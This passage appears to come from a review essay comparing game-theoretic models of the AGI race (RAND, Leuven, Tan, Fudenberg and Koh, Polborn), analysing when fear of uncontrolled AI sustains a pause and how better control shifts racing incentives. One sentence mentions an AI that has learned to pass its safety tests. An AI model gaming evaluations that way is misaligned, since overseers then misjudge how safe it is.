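Once control is reliable and the prize has grown, the left side of the example is 28 − 20, or 8. With a 10% yearly chance of AGI, restraint holds if a cautious country earns about 0.9 a year more than it would by accelerating alone. With a 50% chance, that difference must exceed 8. Abraham and colleagues conclude that cooperation is easier when AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, but this follows only if C is larger than F. It seems at least as likely that the faster country would earn more before AGI arrives by selling better products sooner, in which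 case a long wait would make acceleration more tempting.

Restraint does better when countries can respond to each other. Under a "grim trigger", both keep to the baseline until one accelerates, and after that both accelerate until AGI arrives. If interim returns are the same whatever the countries do, the condition for restraint reduces to

(1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B) < c.

A country that cheats gets better odds for only one round, but it incurs c no matter when AGI arrives. With a 10% yearly chance of AGI, the expected gain falls from 28 to 2.8, far below the remaining cost of 20. Restraint therefore still holds after the same improvement in control that ended it in the one-off game. It fails only if the chance of AGI arriving within the year exceeds about 71%.

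This is probably too reassuring. In the model, each round's odds depend only on the pace chosen in that round, so a country that has accelerated for a year has no lead once its rival responds. The rival must also notice the acceleration within the year. The chance of AGI stays fixed in the model, but in reality it would presumably rise as the technology advanced. The last years before AGI would then be the most tempting time to cheat.

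Another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), begins with a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China sabotage each other. In this model, repeated play makes the competition worse, as do new "wonder weapons" and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root adds existential and systemic risks that accumulate over time, so restraint again depends on a danger that both sides share.

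### When a lead lasts

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race in which a lead can persist. Two firms continuously choose how fast to develop AI, while safety advances at a fixed rate g, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed. Once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. A firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's at rate β. The firms can race at top speed or "pace" themselves by staying level with safety.

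The outcome depends on the hazard, roughly the rate at which a race would bring disaster:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), firms starting level with safety cannot sustain pacing.
- Between that value and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is still an equilibrium and a permanent race is not.

In one example, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and a hazard of 0.9 allows either racing or pacing. Halving the hazard to 0.45 would leave only racing. This is much like the switch in the RAND model, except that below the lower cutoff both firms earn more from racing together than from pacing together, so unlike players in a prisoner's dilemma, they no longer want restraint at all. A high hazard rules out a permanent race, something that never happens in the RAND model. The leading firm can reduce the danger by slowing down even if its rival doesn't, because risk depends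 on the most advanced system.

In the model, better control over AI can also support restraint, depending on what it changes. A lower hazard favours racing because it makes running ahead of safety less dangerous, while faster progress on safety favours pacing because firms that stay level with it sacrifice less growth. In the same example, with the hazard held constant at 0.45, raising g from 0.5 to 0.75 halves both cutoffs, and pacing becomes possible again.

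Secrecy weakens restraint because a firm that can hide its internal systems for a year can race for that year before its rival reacts, and it keeps the resulting lead. At moderate hazards, pacing lasts only if this delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay.

An earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), examines firms whose decision to stop is permanent. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither continues past a certain level of risk, because a firm that stops there can count on its rival to follow. Joint racing, which is always a stable outcome in the RAND model, is therefore not stable in this case. But if each firm learns late that the other has stopped, and strongly suspects that the other never will, every equilibrium ends in disaster.

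### What each side expects of the other

In the RAND model, a country's choice can depend on what it expects its rival to do. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) gives some support for this. In the experiment, pairs of people chose repeatedly between safe development and unsafe development, which was faster and paid more. Unsafe choices raised a player's risk of a setback, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

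Players in the 60% and 90% groups chose the unsafe option about equally often. They were more likely to choose it if their opponent had just done so, though this finding came from exploratory work after the planned hypotheses had failed. Falling behind also seemed to encourage unsafe choices, but the effect was statistically significant in only some versions of the analysis. Each player's risk was private, so the experiment provides little evidence about how people respond to a shared loss.

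Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries have the same beliefs about risks and rewards. Restraint is more fragile without this assumption. In the original example, suppose one country still puts c at 30, while the other trusts its engineers and puts it at 10. The confident country will accelerate whatever its rival does, because its gain of 16 exceeds its c of 10. If the cautious country foresees this, it will accelerate too, since it estimates that holding back alone is worth 14 and joining the race is worth 30. Restraint can fail because one government believes that control is reliable, even if that belief is wrong.

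The countries in the RAND model are also identical, with the same stakes and the same chance of winning if they move at the same pace. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that one country might gain more from winning, or be better able to push the risks onto others. A country that is ahead may also have different reasons to pause than one trying to catch up.

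## The Leuven model: how large a feared loss makes states pause

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* drops the assumption that the two countries are identical and instead models a leader and a laggard. Edward Roussel and six co-authors, most of them at KU Leuven in Belgium, wrote it to answer critics who say that no state would pause work on superintelligence out of self-interest. In their model, an uncontrolled superintelligence can be far worse for both countries than losing the race. Their formulas show how large the feared loss must be for pausing to be a state's best choice.

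### Racing, pausing and the winner's risk

Each state chooses once whether to race or pause. Five quantities determine what it can expect:

- Δ is the capability gap, meaning the leader's advantage in computing power, research progress and wealth. It is 0 when the two are equal.
- W is the winner's advantage, the model's version of the first-mover gap. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − W, so with W = 1 the loser gets nothing.
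- C is the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, or the shared loss. Both states get −C if the winner loses control. If C is 5, a disaster is five times as bad as a safe win is good.
- s is the safety level, which works as the chance of control. It is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races.
- σ is the uncertainty. When it is small, a slight difference in capability almost settles who wins. When it is large, luck matters more.

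Racing makes a state faster as well as more dangerous. The speed advantage is B = (1 − s)/σ. With σ = 0.1, a racing state has B = 1.5. Against an equally capable rival that pauses, this advantage raises its chance of winning from 50% to 82%.

In the model, only the winner's safety level matters, so a reckless state that loses harms nobody. A pause only delays the race, and one of the two states still wins. The formulas rest on the assumptions that a pause removes all risk and that the delay has no downside, both of which favour pausing. If careful development left some danger, a state would have to fear disaster more before it preferred to pause.

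Roussel and colleagues base the 15% risk from racing on surveys of AI researchers. In one survey of over 2,700 respondents, between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. This makes 15% a reasonable illustration, but the model depends on the difference in risk between a race and a pause, which the surveys did not measure.

### Two thresholds

Suppose two equally capable states face each other, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1. If one state pauses, the other has an expected payoff of 0.5 from pausing too. If the other state races, it wins 82% of the time but loses control in 15% of those wins, so the overall chance of disaster is about 12%. Racing is then worth roughly 0.70 − 0.12C, which falls below 0.5 once C exceeds about 1.6, making a joint pause stable.

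Pausing is much harder to justify against a rival that races. The state that pauses wins only 18% of the time, and the chance of disaster is still 12%, because the racing rival usually wins. If the state races too, it wins half the time and the chance of disaster is 15%. Pausing lowers its chance of winning by 32 percentage points but reduces the risk of disaster by less than three. Pausing is worthwhile only if C exceeds about 8.9.

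The general conditions use r, the chance that the rival wins when both states choose the same pace. A state does best to join a pause if

C > W(1 − e^(−B))r / (1 − s) − 1,

and to pause even against a racing rival if

C > sW(e^B − 1)r / (1 − s) − 1.

For the leader, r = 1 / (1 + e^(Δ/σ)), which is less than one half. For the laggard, r is the leader's chance of winning. The paper plots these thresholds as curves, and the numbers in this section are calculations from its formulas. A smaller prize makes pausing easier. For example, reducing W from 1 to 0.7 lowers the two thresholds to about 0.8 and 5.9.

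In the model's formulas, a joint pause becomes stable well before the expected payoff of racing turns negative. At the first threshold, racing against a pausing rival is still worth 0.5. *The Selfish Moratorium*, a shorter essay on the model from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, instead explains that a moratorium becomes stable because that payoff turns negative. In a mutual race, each side's expected payoff turns negative when C passes about 2.8, but neither gains by pausing alone until C reaches 8.9. Between those values, two states can be stuck in a race that each considers worse than a safe defeat.

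*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds a similar trap for companies. In its model, once the market exceeds a critical size, firms race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value.

### Four outcomes

Roussel and colleagues distinguish four strategic "worlds" by which outcomes are stable:

- In **Preemption**, the only stable outcome is that both race.
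- In **Trust**, a joint pause and a joint race are both stable. This is the coordination game.
- In **Subversion**, the leader pauses and the laggard races.
- In **Safe Harmony**, the only stable outcome is that both pause.

With equal states and the numbers above, Preemption applies when C is below 1.6, Trust when it is between 1.6 and 8.9, and Safe Harmony when it is above 8.9. Subversion doesn't apply here because it requires a clear leader.

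Suppose Δ is 0.2, which gives the leader an 88% chance of winning if both move at the same pace, and C is 2.5. If the laggard races, the leader can keep its 88% chance by racing too, but the risk of disaster is then 15%. If the leader pauses, its chance of winning falls to 62%, but the risk of disaster falls below 6% because only a victory by the laggard would be dangerous, so the leader does better to pause. The laggard fears disaster just as much, but it races because racing roughly triples its chance of winning, from 12% to 38%, and without racing it would almost certainly lose.

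At this capability gap, Subversion, where the leader pauses and the laggard races, holds when C is between about 1.4 and 3.6. Below that range both race, and above it both pause. With these values of s and σ, Subversion can arise only if the leader's chance of winning at equal pace is above roughly 79%. A larger lead therefore makes the leader more willing to pause and the laggard less willing, so a treaty would have to offer the laggard something that the leader doesn't need.

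The danger a racing laggard poses depends on what creates the risk. In the Leuven model, the laggard may win with an AI it cannot control, whereas in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* by Fudenberg and Koh, a laggard that races to catch up with a pausing leader adds no danger.

### What happens when racing becomes safer

Suppose better alignment methods reduce the risk of racing from 15% to 5%, raising s from 0.85 to 0.95. The effect depends on whether a racing state is as fast as before. The table again assumes equal states, W = 1 and σ = 0.1.

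| | Speed advantage B | A joint pause is stable if C exceeds | Pausing is best even against a racing rival if C exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original race (s = 0.85) | 1.5 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Safer race at the same speed (s = 0.95) | 1.5 | 6.8 | 32 |
| Safer but slower race (s = 0.95) | 0.5 | 2.9 | 5.2 |

In the middle row, the engineers have made AI easier to control without slowing development. Racing brings the same advantage as before, but its risk of disaster falls from 15% to 5%, so states must fear disaster far more before they pause. If C is 5, two states that could have kept a joint pause now both race, and the risk of disaster rises from zero under the pause to 5%.

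The bottom row follows the paper's assumption that speed comes from neglecting safety, so a state that takes only a third of the risk gets only a third of the speed advantage. A joint pause is harder to sustain than in the original race, because a state can break it at less risk. But a state that pauses while its rival races wins 38% of the time instead of 18%, so it will keep pausing alone even if it fears disaster less.

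The two versions diverge further as racing becomes safer. If speed stays the same, both thresholds rise without limit, and at 99% safety a joint pause requires C to exceed about 38. If speed falls with risk, both thresholds approach 4, so states with a C above 4 can always sustain a joint pause.

Reliable control as a technical achievement fits the middle row better. Alignment research aims to make a given system safer, whereas the bottom row describes a government that decides to cut fewer corners. Some methods would also slow development, for instance by requiring long tests before each new model, and their effect would lie between the two rows. A method that lets laboratories hand more research to their AI could even speed up the race. Roussel and colleagues do not separate these cases, because in their model s is a policy that each state chooses.

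Safer racing can also end a leader's unilateral pause. In the Subversion example, C is 2.5. If s rose to 0.95 at the same speed, the leader would keep pausing only if C were about 6.9 or more, so it would race too. The overall risk of disaster would fall only from just under 6% to 5%, even though racing itself had become three times as safe.

### Mistaken confidence in control

States act on how safe they believe racing is. Suppose C is 5 and racing is 85% safe, so that a joint pause would be stable. If both governments believe racing is 95% safe, they race, because C is below the threshold of 6.8 for that safety level. Each thinks racing against a pausing rival is worth about 0.57, compared with 0.5 for a joint pause, when it is actually worth about 0.08.

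Here B, the speed advantage from racing, must stay at 1.5, because a mistaken belief about safety does not slow the laboratories down. If the governments also thought that racing would bring a speed advantage of only 0.5, the threshold would be 2.9 and they could still keep the pause.

Once both race, each expects a payoff of about 0.2, but the true payoff is about −0.3. As in the RAND model, one overconfident government is enough to start the race, because the other would pause against a racing rival only if C reached 8.9, and here C is 5.

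The opposite mistake does no harm in this model. If racing were 95% safe and both governments thought it 85% safe, they could keep their pause and both would be better off than in a race. That result depends on assuming that waiting has no downside. A government that expected superintelligence to cure diseases or end poverty would count every year of unnecessary delay as a loss.

Roussel and colleagues treat C as objective and the same for both states, and they leave differing beliefs about it for later work. False confidence in s may be the more pressing problem, since a government can get it from a safety test that its AI has learned to pass.

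### Races decided by small leads

In Roussel and colleagues' formula, σ measures how far luck decides which of the two states wins. They describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in the formula one state always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) studies the inverse of σ, called decisiveness, which is high when a small lead in performance is almost sure to bring victory.

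In the Leuven model, each of two states has a fixed research capability and chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. Each unit of safety reduces its performance by one unit. The winner then uses the technology, which works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster for both states. If the technology works, the loser's payoff is 1 − η, where η stands for "enmity" and plays the same role as W.

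More decisive races are usually more dangerous because a small cut in safety greatly increases a state's chance of winning. When luck dominates, the same cut barely changes that chance, and both states develop the technology at full safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that when states do not know each other's capabilities, the risk rises with decisiveness unless the risk is zero. For races with public capabilities, they prove only that an extremely decisive race is riskier than one decided almost wholly by luck. In their simulations of such races, the risk climbs sharply as decisiveness increases, then declines slightly when decisiveness is very high.

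The Leuven formulas have the same implication. Doubling σ from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the two thresholds for equal states from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 2.2. Reliable control might lower σ, because research programmes would stall or go wrong at random less often and a lead would produce results more consistently. If so, control would make the race more decisive and the prize more useful, though neither model includes this link between control and σ.

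The risk also depends on what states know about each other. If that information is public, a state that is far behind may stop competing, but two close rivals may see that a little less safety would win the race. In most of the cases that Emery-Xu and colleagues simulate, making the information public reduces the risk unless the race is highly decisive.

The paper illustrates the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles quickly instead of giving up, and by 1961 it had 40 while the Soviet Union had four. The public launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, illustrates the danger of openness, because it revealed a close rival and started a race to catch up.

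The paper's evidence on decisiveness comes from the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the American and British governments were much more confident of success. Spending on the Manhattan Project then rose to 0.4% of American GDP by 1944. The United States later tested the bomb even though the physicist Edward Teller had feared that a nuclear reaction might ignite the atmosphere. But the United States had also entered the war during this period, so we can't separate the effect of greater certainty from the effect of having an enemy.

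Their basic model also understates the fear of disaster, because it treats a disaster as no worse than the most complete defeat. In an extension, some states mind a disaster less than others, as autocracies perhaps would. A democracy facing such a rival lowers its safety level, even though it fears the disaster as much as before. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager advise readers in an online forum summary of the paper not to rely heavily on any single model, including their own.

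### Is the feared loss growing?

Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm of losing control is growing and that a moratorium may therefore be closer than most people assume. They cite two polls and a 2023 open letter for a six-month pause, which attracted more than 30,000 signatures. In the YouGov poll, also from 2023, 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 61% of Americans said that AI posed risks to humanity.

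President Biden also ordered developers to share safety test results with the federal government, and 28 countries signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of advanced AI. By May 2024, eleven countries and the European Union had agreed to form a network of AI safety institutes.

This shows that concern is widespread and that governments have taken it seriously enough to create institutions, but it doesn't establish that C is rising. The two polls are from the same year and asked different questions, so they can't show a trend. They also measured public opinion, while the model depends on how leaders weigh a disaster against winning. A person who says that AI poses risks may mean that a disaster is likely, which concerns s, or that it would be terrible, which concerns C.

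The policy evidence has a similar gap, because a government can open a safety institute and keep racing. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Two of the paper's authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the open letter and ran some of the other polls the paper cites. The essay by Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven is more cautious about the present and concedes that the major powers still seem to think the benefits of racing outweigh the costs.

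Neither text offers much evidence about Chinese leaders. A reader of the essay commented that the race is mostly an American idea, and that China is more interested in spreading cheap models through its industry. If that is right, China's W may be small, and China could prefer a joint pause even without a great fear of disaster.

Statements by company leaders in 2026 bear more directly on the first threshold. Fudenberg and Koh recount in *Racing to Ruin* that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked in January whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He said, "I think so." One would expect this answer from a player in the Trust outcome. But such a promise is easy to make when nobody expects the condition to be met, and the model describes states, while Hassabis runs a company.

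A more recent agreement shows how leaders can respond to danger without slowing down. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) examines the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six leading AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits, but it has no penalties and does not limit the speed of development.

Gan models three laboratories that choose how much computing power to spend on making AI more capable. In an illustrative scenario with a 75% chance of catastrophe, they pass through the most dangerous period in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff. They hurry for two reasons. Each wants to win the commercial prize, and each bears only part of the danger its own speed creates. Removing the contest for the prize first closes more than 90% of the gap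 in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule. This share falls to 69% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, and it is smaller in both cases if Gan removes the other motive first. The result also depends partly on the set-up, because Gan chose the strength of the contest to make the laboratories race at the assumed speed.

In the 75% scenario, making every laboratory spend 25% of its computing power on safety research instead of 5% would reduce the risk to about 54%. The common rule on speed would reduce it to about 4%. In the Leuven model, audits that work would raise s without changing B, so the signatories would need to fear disaster more to prefer a pause.

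## Tan's model: why a shared catastrophe may deter neither side

In the Leuven model, states pause if they fear an uncontrolled superintelligence enough. David Tan, a finance researcher, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (released December 2025, revised May 2026). Tan studies the last stage of a race, when each side must either deploy its AI or risk letting the other deploy first. He argues that a disaster hurting both sides equally gives neither a reason to wait, however large it is.

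### Leader and follower

The game has two players and ends as soon as one of them deploys AGI. That player is the leader and the other is the follower. Five quantities determine what they can expect:

- V is the value of an AGI that its owner controls.
- π is the chance of control. It rises with the time spent on safety research, but more and more slowly.
- D is the shared loss, which both players suffer if the leader's AGI escapes control.
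- S is the second mover's share of V. Tan expects it to be close to 0, because the winner would dominate the loser in every field.
- I is the cost of deploying, which only the leader pays.

The leader's expected payoff is

(1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I,

and the follower's is

SπV − (1 − π)D.

The term (1 − π)D appears in both, because a follower that gave up the prize is still exposed to an accident with the leader's AGI. Subtracting the second payoff from the first gives the gain from leading:

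(1 − 2S)πV − I.

This is the model's first-mover gap, minus the cost of deploying. D has dropped out, which Tan calls the "cancellation effect". The chance of control remains in the expression because the leader collects the prize only if it controls its AGI.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that S is 0, I is 10, D is 1,000, V is 100 and π is 0.5. The leader's expected payoff is −460 and the follower's is −500. Both are terrible, but leading is better by 40. If D were 10,000, the payoffs would be −4,960 and −5,000, and leading would still be better by 40.

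### The suicide region

A player starts to prefer leading to following when V reaches

I / [(1 − 2S)π],

which is 20 in the example. Tan calls this the preemption threshold. The leader's own payoff becomes positive only when V reaches

[I + (1 − π)D] / [(1 − S)π],

which is 1,020. This is the survival threshold, and Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region". If V lies inside it, each player would rather deploy than let the other deploy, even though the leader expects to lose heavily.

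A larger D raises the survival threshold but does not change the preemption threshold. With D at 10,000, the region between them would run from 20 to 10,020. Tan concludes that a greater danger does not slow the race and makes it ruinous over a wider range of values.

In a follow-up paper, *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, Kapelko (2026) corrects one of Tan's formulas, showing that the region exists only if D is greater than IS / [(1 − 2S)(1 − π)]. If the winner takes everything, any D above zero meets this condition.

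Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A state considering a first strike might destroy its rival's arsenal, but otherwise it suffers retaliation. If it waits, it survives, so it strikes only when the expected payoff of striking is positive. More destructive weapons therefore make a first strike less attractive. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy*, a January 2026 version of the argument for policymakers, concludes that mutually assured destruction no longer deters anyone in an AGI race and is "merely a baseline condition".

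With S at 0, though, Tan's formula for the nuclear threshold is the same as the one for the survival threshold. If π is now the chance that the strike succeeds, the threshold in the example is again 1,020. The two cases differ only in what a player gets by waiting. The nuclear power that waits is safe, because Tan assumes its rival will wait too, while the AGI developer that waits has a rival that deploys.

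### What better control does to the race

The next table keeps the other numbers fixed and changes only the chance of control, which is the same for both players.

| Chance of control π | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff | Gain from leading | Suicide region, in values of V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −460 | −500 | 40 | 20 to 1,020 |
| 0.8 | −130 | −200 | 70 | 12.5 to 262.5 |
| 0.95 | 35 | −50 | 85 | 10.5 to 63 |
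| 1 | 90 | 0 | 90 | None |

Raising π from 0.5 to 0.95 more than doubles the gain from leading. It also makes racing ruinous in fewer cases, because the top of the suicide region falls from 1,020 to about 63. An AGI worth 100 is well inside the region when π is 0.5 and above it when π is 0.95. For an AGI of that value, the leader breaks even when π is about 0.92.

In Tan's model, unlike in the RAND model, better control strengthens the incentive to race only by raising the prize, because fear of an accident was not restraining either player. The follower's payoff rises from −500 to −50, but the leader's rises by slightly more.

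The effect would be larger if the payoffs matched Tan's description of defeat. He writes that the loser's sovereignty disappears, but a follower whose rival controls its AGI gets SπV, which is never negative. If subjugation meant a loss of 200 for the follower, the gain from leading would be 140 at a π of 0.5 and 275 at a π of 0.95.

A race can have a positive payoff for the leader even when the two players' combined payoff is negative. At a π of 0.95, the combined payoff is −15. Tan compares the race with a planner who counts both sides' losses and would wait to deploy until V reached about 116. By this standard, even a leader that deploys only when its own payoff is positive would deploy too early.

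Kapelko wants to close the suicide region by improving control. A regulator would arrange for laboratories to share computing power and data, charge them a fee and spend the money on alignment research. Kapelko proves that the region would close in finite time if little of this research also speeds up AI capabilities. But better control would also increase the incentive to win. If S were 0.1 in the example, the region would close at a π of about 0.999. The gain from leading would then be about 70, compared with 30 at a π of 0.5.

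Tan proposes two remedies, which are to share the prize and to make the leader alone liable for failure. The liability doesn't cancel out as the shared catastrophe does, because the follower doesn't pay it. With π at 0.5, a liability of 100 would turn the gain of 40 into a loss of 10. With π at 0.95, it would only reduce the gain from 85 to 80, because the leader would be unlikely to have to pay. Tan calculates that the liability would have to be 2D to match the planner's choice, and admits that nobody could post that much. Kapelko adds that both remedies need an authority that can compel states, and none exists.

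### The saviour premium

So far both players have had the same chance of control. Tan also considers a player that trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. For this player, following is more dangerous than leading, so D no longer cancels. With S at 0, the gain from leading is

π_self V − I + D(π_self − π_rival).

Tan calls the last term the "saviour premium". Suppose a player puts its own chance of control at 0.9 and its rival's at 0.6. The gain from leading is then 90 − 10 + 300, or 380, compared with 90 if both sides had perfect control. The player would want to deploy first even if the AGI were worth nothing to it, to stop the rival from doing so. Doubt about control can therefore make the race more intense than reliable control would, if each side mainly doubts the other's control.

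It matters a great deal whose control improves:

| Own chance of control | Rival's chance of control | Gain from leading |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 380 |
| 0.99 | 0.6 | 479 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 80 |
| 1 | 1 | 90 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | −250 |

In this model, the player has more reason to race if it makes a safety breakthrough and keeps it secret, but loses most of its reason if it gives its existing methods to the rival. Sharing safety methods reduces the incentive to race more than improving them does, so it matters whether companies would keep their alignment methods secret, a question Aschenbrenner left open.

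In the last row, the premium works in reverse, and a player that considers its rival much safer would rather follow. Even a small difference would be enough. A player that put its own chance at 0.6 would prefer to follow any rival it put above 0.65. A large shared loss can therefore restrain a side that rates its own safety work below its rival's.

Tan doesn't explore this case, presumably because few people building AI are modest. He cites Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who have all justified competing at the frontier partly by saying that someone responsible needs to be there. The argument is popular with company leaders, but they also have commercial reasons to make it, so it is hard to tell how much fear of rivals motivates them.

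In Tan's model, the developer that fears disaster most may be the one that hurries. Each rival may think it is the safer one, but they can't both be right. If each put its own figure at 0.9 and its rival's at 0.6, as in the example, but the true figure was 0.6 for both, the leader would expect a payoff of −20 but face −350. Tan connects this with the "unilateralist's curse", in which one actor's misjudgement is enough to cause an outcome that others would have avoided.

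In Tan's model, a "warning shot", meaning a serious but survivable AI accident, raises each player's estimate of D. This has no effect on the race if the players trust each other's safety work equally and speeds it up if they don't, although many people expect such an accident to make governments more cautious. Doubling D to 2,000 would raise the gain from leading from 380 to 680.

But people would probably also learn something about π from an accident. If the player in the example lowered its estimate of its own chance of control from 0.9 to 0.7 and left its estimate of its rival's at 0.6, its gain would fall to 260, even with D doubled. An accident might therefore slow a developer whose own system caused it and encourage one that could blame somebody else.

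### If neither side has to deploy

The most important omission in Tan's model is a payoff for both sides holding back. A player can only lead or follow, so somebody always deploys. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* gives each side 0 if neither builds. The next table adds this outcome to Tan's numbers, with V at 100 and equal chances of leading if both players rush.

| | π = 0.5 | π = 0.95 |
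|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 |
| Deploy while the rival holds back | −460 | 35 |
| Both rush to deploy | −480 | −7.5 |
| Hold back while the rival deploys | −500 | −50 |

With π at 0.5 this is a coordination game, and with π at 0.95 it is a prisoner's dilemma.

The switch happens exactly at Tan's survival threshold, because deploying alone beats joint restraint only if the leader's payoff is above zero. The suicide region is therefore the range of values in which fear could lead both sides to keep a pause, if each expected the other to keep it. Better control shrinks this range enough that an AGI worth 100 falls outside it. Winning the race is then no longer ruinous, and for the same reason a pause no longer holds without enforcement.

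This largely reconciles Tan with Abraham and colleagues, whose shared cost c also cancels out once the rival accelerates. Tan describes their paper as a model of countries that can still decide whether to race, while he assumes the rival will accelerate. In both models, fear of a shared disaster can prevent a race, but it does little to restrain a country whose rival is certain to deploy.

Tan's model doesn't establish which situation the United States and China are in. Tan thinks the race is well under way, and notes that it sped up in 2024 and 2025 just as experts were warning of extinction. OpenAI also disbanded its team for controlling superhuman AI in May 2024. But these things could also have happened in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, or if leaders didn't believe the warnings. Tan places today's race inside the suicide region without estimating V, π or D.

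People may also take risks in a race when the danger falls on them alone, as they did in the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han. A private risk cannot cancel out, so racing despite danger is weak evidence of the cancellation effect.

Allowing both sides to hold back also changes the comparison with nuclear weapons. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* treats a nuclear standoff as a coordination game too. In its example, each side gets 0 if both refrain, and a side that strikes alone gets −2 because the other retaliates. If the rival is going to strike anyway, a side gets −4 by striking and −5 by refraining. Deterrence works in this example because each side expects the other to refrain, and Tan leaves that expectation out of the AGI race.

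Tan's discussion of monitoring suggests that this expectation could return. If inspections showed that a rival could not deploy for a long time, he thinks the leader could ignore the threat of pre-emption and wait until deployment was worthwhile on its own terms. The size of D would then matter again. He also warns that inspections might show a lagging side that its rival was about to deploy, provoking a last-minute rush to deploy an unsafe system.

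### Fear during a race

Even against a racing rival, the shared loss cancels out in Tan's model only because a player that waits can neither win nor make the outcome safer. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, by contrast, a state that pauses can still win with a safe AI, so a large enough fear of disaster can make it pause even when its rival races.

Tan also compares the options at a single moment, although his π rises with time. Suppose both players know that they could wait for a fixed period and then deploy, with equal chances of leading. If the wait raised π from 0.5 to 0.6, each could expect −375 from waiting, compared with −460 from deploying alone at once. Each would therefore wait if it expected the other to. In this version, a larger disaster does favour waiting. With D at 1,000, the wait would have to raise π by about two percentage points to be worthwhile, but a fifth of a percentage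 point would be enough with D at 10,000.

The result depends on how fast the players can act. If either can deploy at any moment, each will want to move just before the other, so a joint wait that is supposed to end in deployment breaks down. If deployment takes months of visible preparation, a joint wait is more plausible. Tan leaves the question of when best to deploy to later research.

The game also stops at the first deployment, so a follower can never add to the danger. In a comment on *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, its author points out that a joint pause might become the only stable outcome if the loser's AI could cause a disaster too. Suppose both players deployed and each AI had an independent 50% chance of escaping control. The chance of disaster would be 75% instead of 50%, so joining the race would add 250 to a player's expected loss, far more than the 20 it gains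 by rushing in the table above. This objection is weaker if the first superintelligence could prevent any other from operating, as the author assumes in the post.

In a separate model, from Polborn's *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), the threat of a shared catastrophe can deter a player from being the first to take extra risk, but not from catching up with a reckless rival. Several players decide how tightly to restrict a dangerous technology. Looser restrictions make a player stronger, and the least restricted player sets the risk for everyone. Complete recklessness is always a stable outcome, because one player's caution cannot reduce a risk that the others are already creating. A safer level can also be stable, because the first player to loosen its restrictions further would increase the danger to itself.

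In Polborn's model, whether that safer level holds depends on how much an advantage in strength affects who wins, and on only one player, the one that values victory most compared with survival. If a small advantage almost guarantees victory, complete recklessness is the only stable outcome, even when every player values winning far less than it fears disaster.

Polborn's main historical case is the wartime fear that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, recalled thinking it "Better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. He later decided to stop the work if the chance of this was above roughly three in a million. Calculations put the chance slightly lower, and the work went on.

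The size of the disaster mattered to Compton at least enough for him to set a limit, although by Tan's reasoning it should not have, since he believed he was in a race with Germany. But Polborn calls the precision of that limit "pure fantasy", because the real uncertainty was whether the physicists had the right model. The first hydrogen bomb with dry fuel that American scientists tested was later two and a half times as powerful as they had calculated. The project's leaders were afraid enough to ask for reassurance, but they accepted it from a calculation that could easily have been wrong.

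### More than two players

Tan assumes two players but argues that the cancellation effect would still hold with more, because D would still appear in everyone's payoff. That seems right for players who can only lead or follow, but it doesn't show whether a race with more players is more dangerous. In Polborn's model, two is the most dangerous number of players if they value victory much less than survival, because with more players each has less chance of winning by taking an extra risk. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find the opposite for companies. When more firms share the same total resources, the industry puts more of those resources into speed and less into safety, and the risk of disaster increases.

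## Safety and performance models: how safer technology can invite more risk

In Tan's model, the shared loss cancels out because a player that waits cannot make the outcome safer. An older group of models lets each developer influence the danger by choosing how much care to take. Their central assumption is that taking more care slows development. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cautiously supports this, noting that firms that invest heavily in reducing risk may fall behind firms that put speed first, and that countries may face the same trade-off if they think others are taking fewer precautions. If care does slow development, developers may respond to a safety advance by going faster.

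### How much care a team takes

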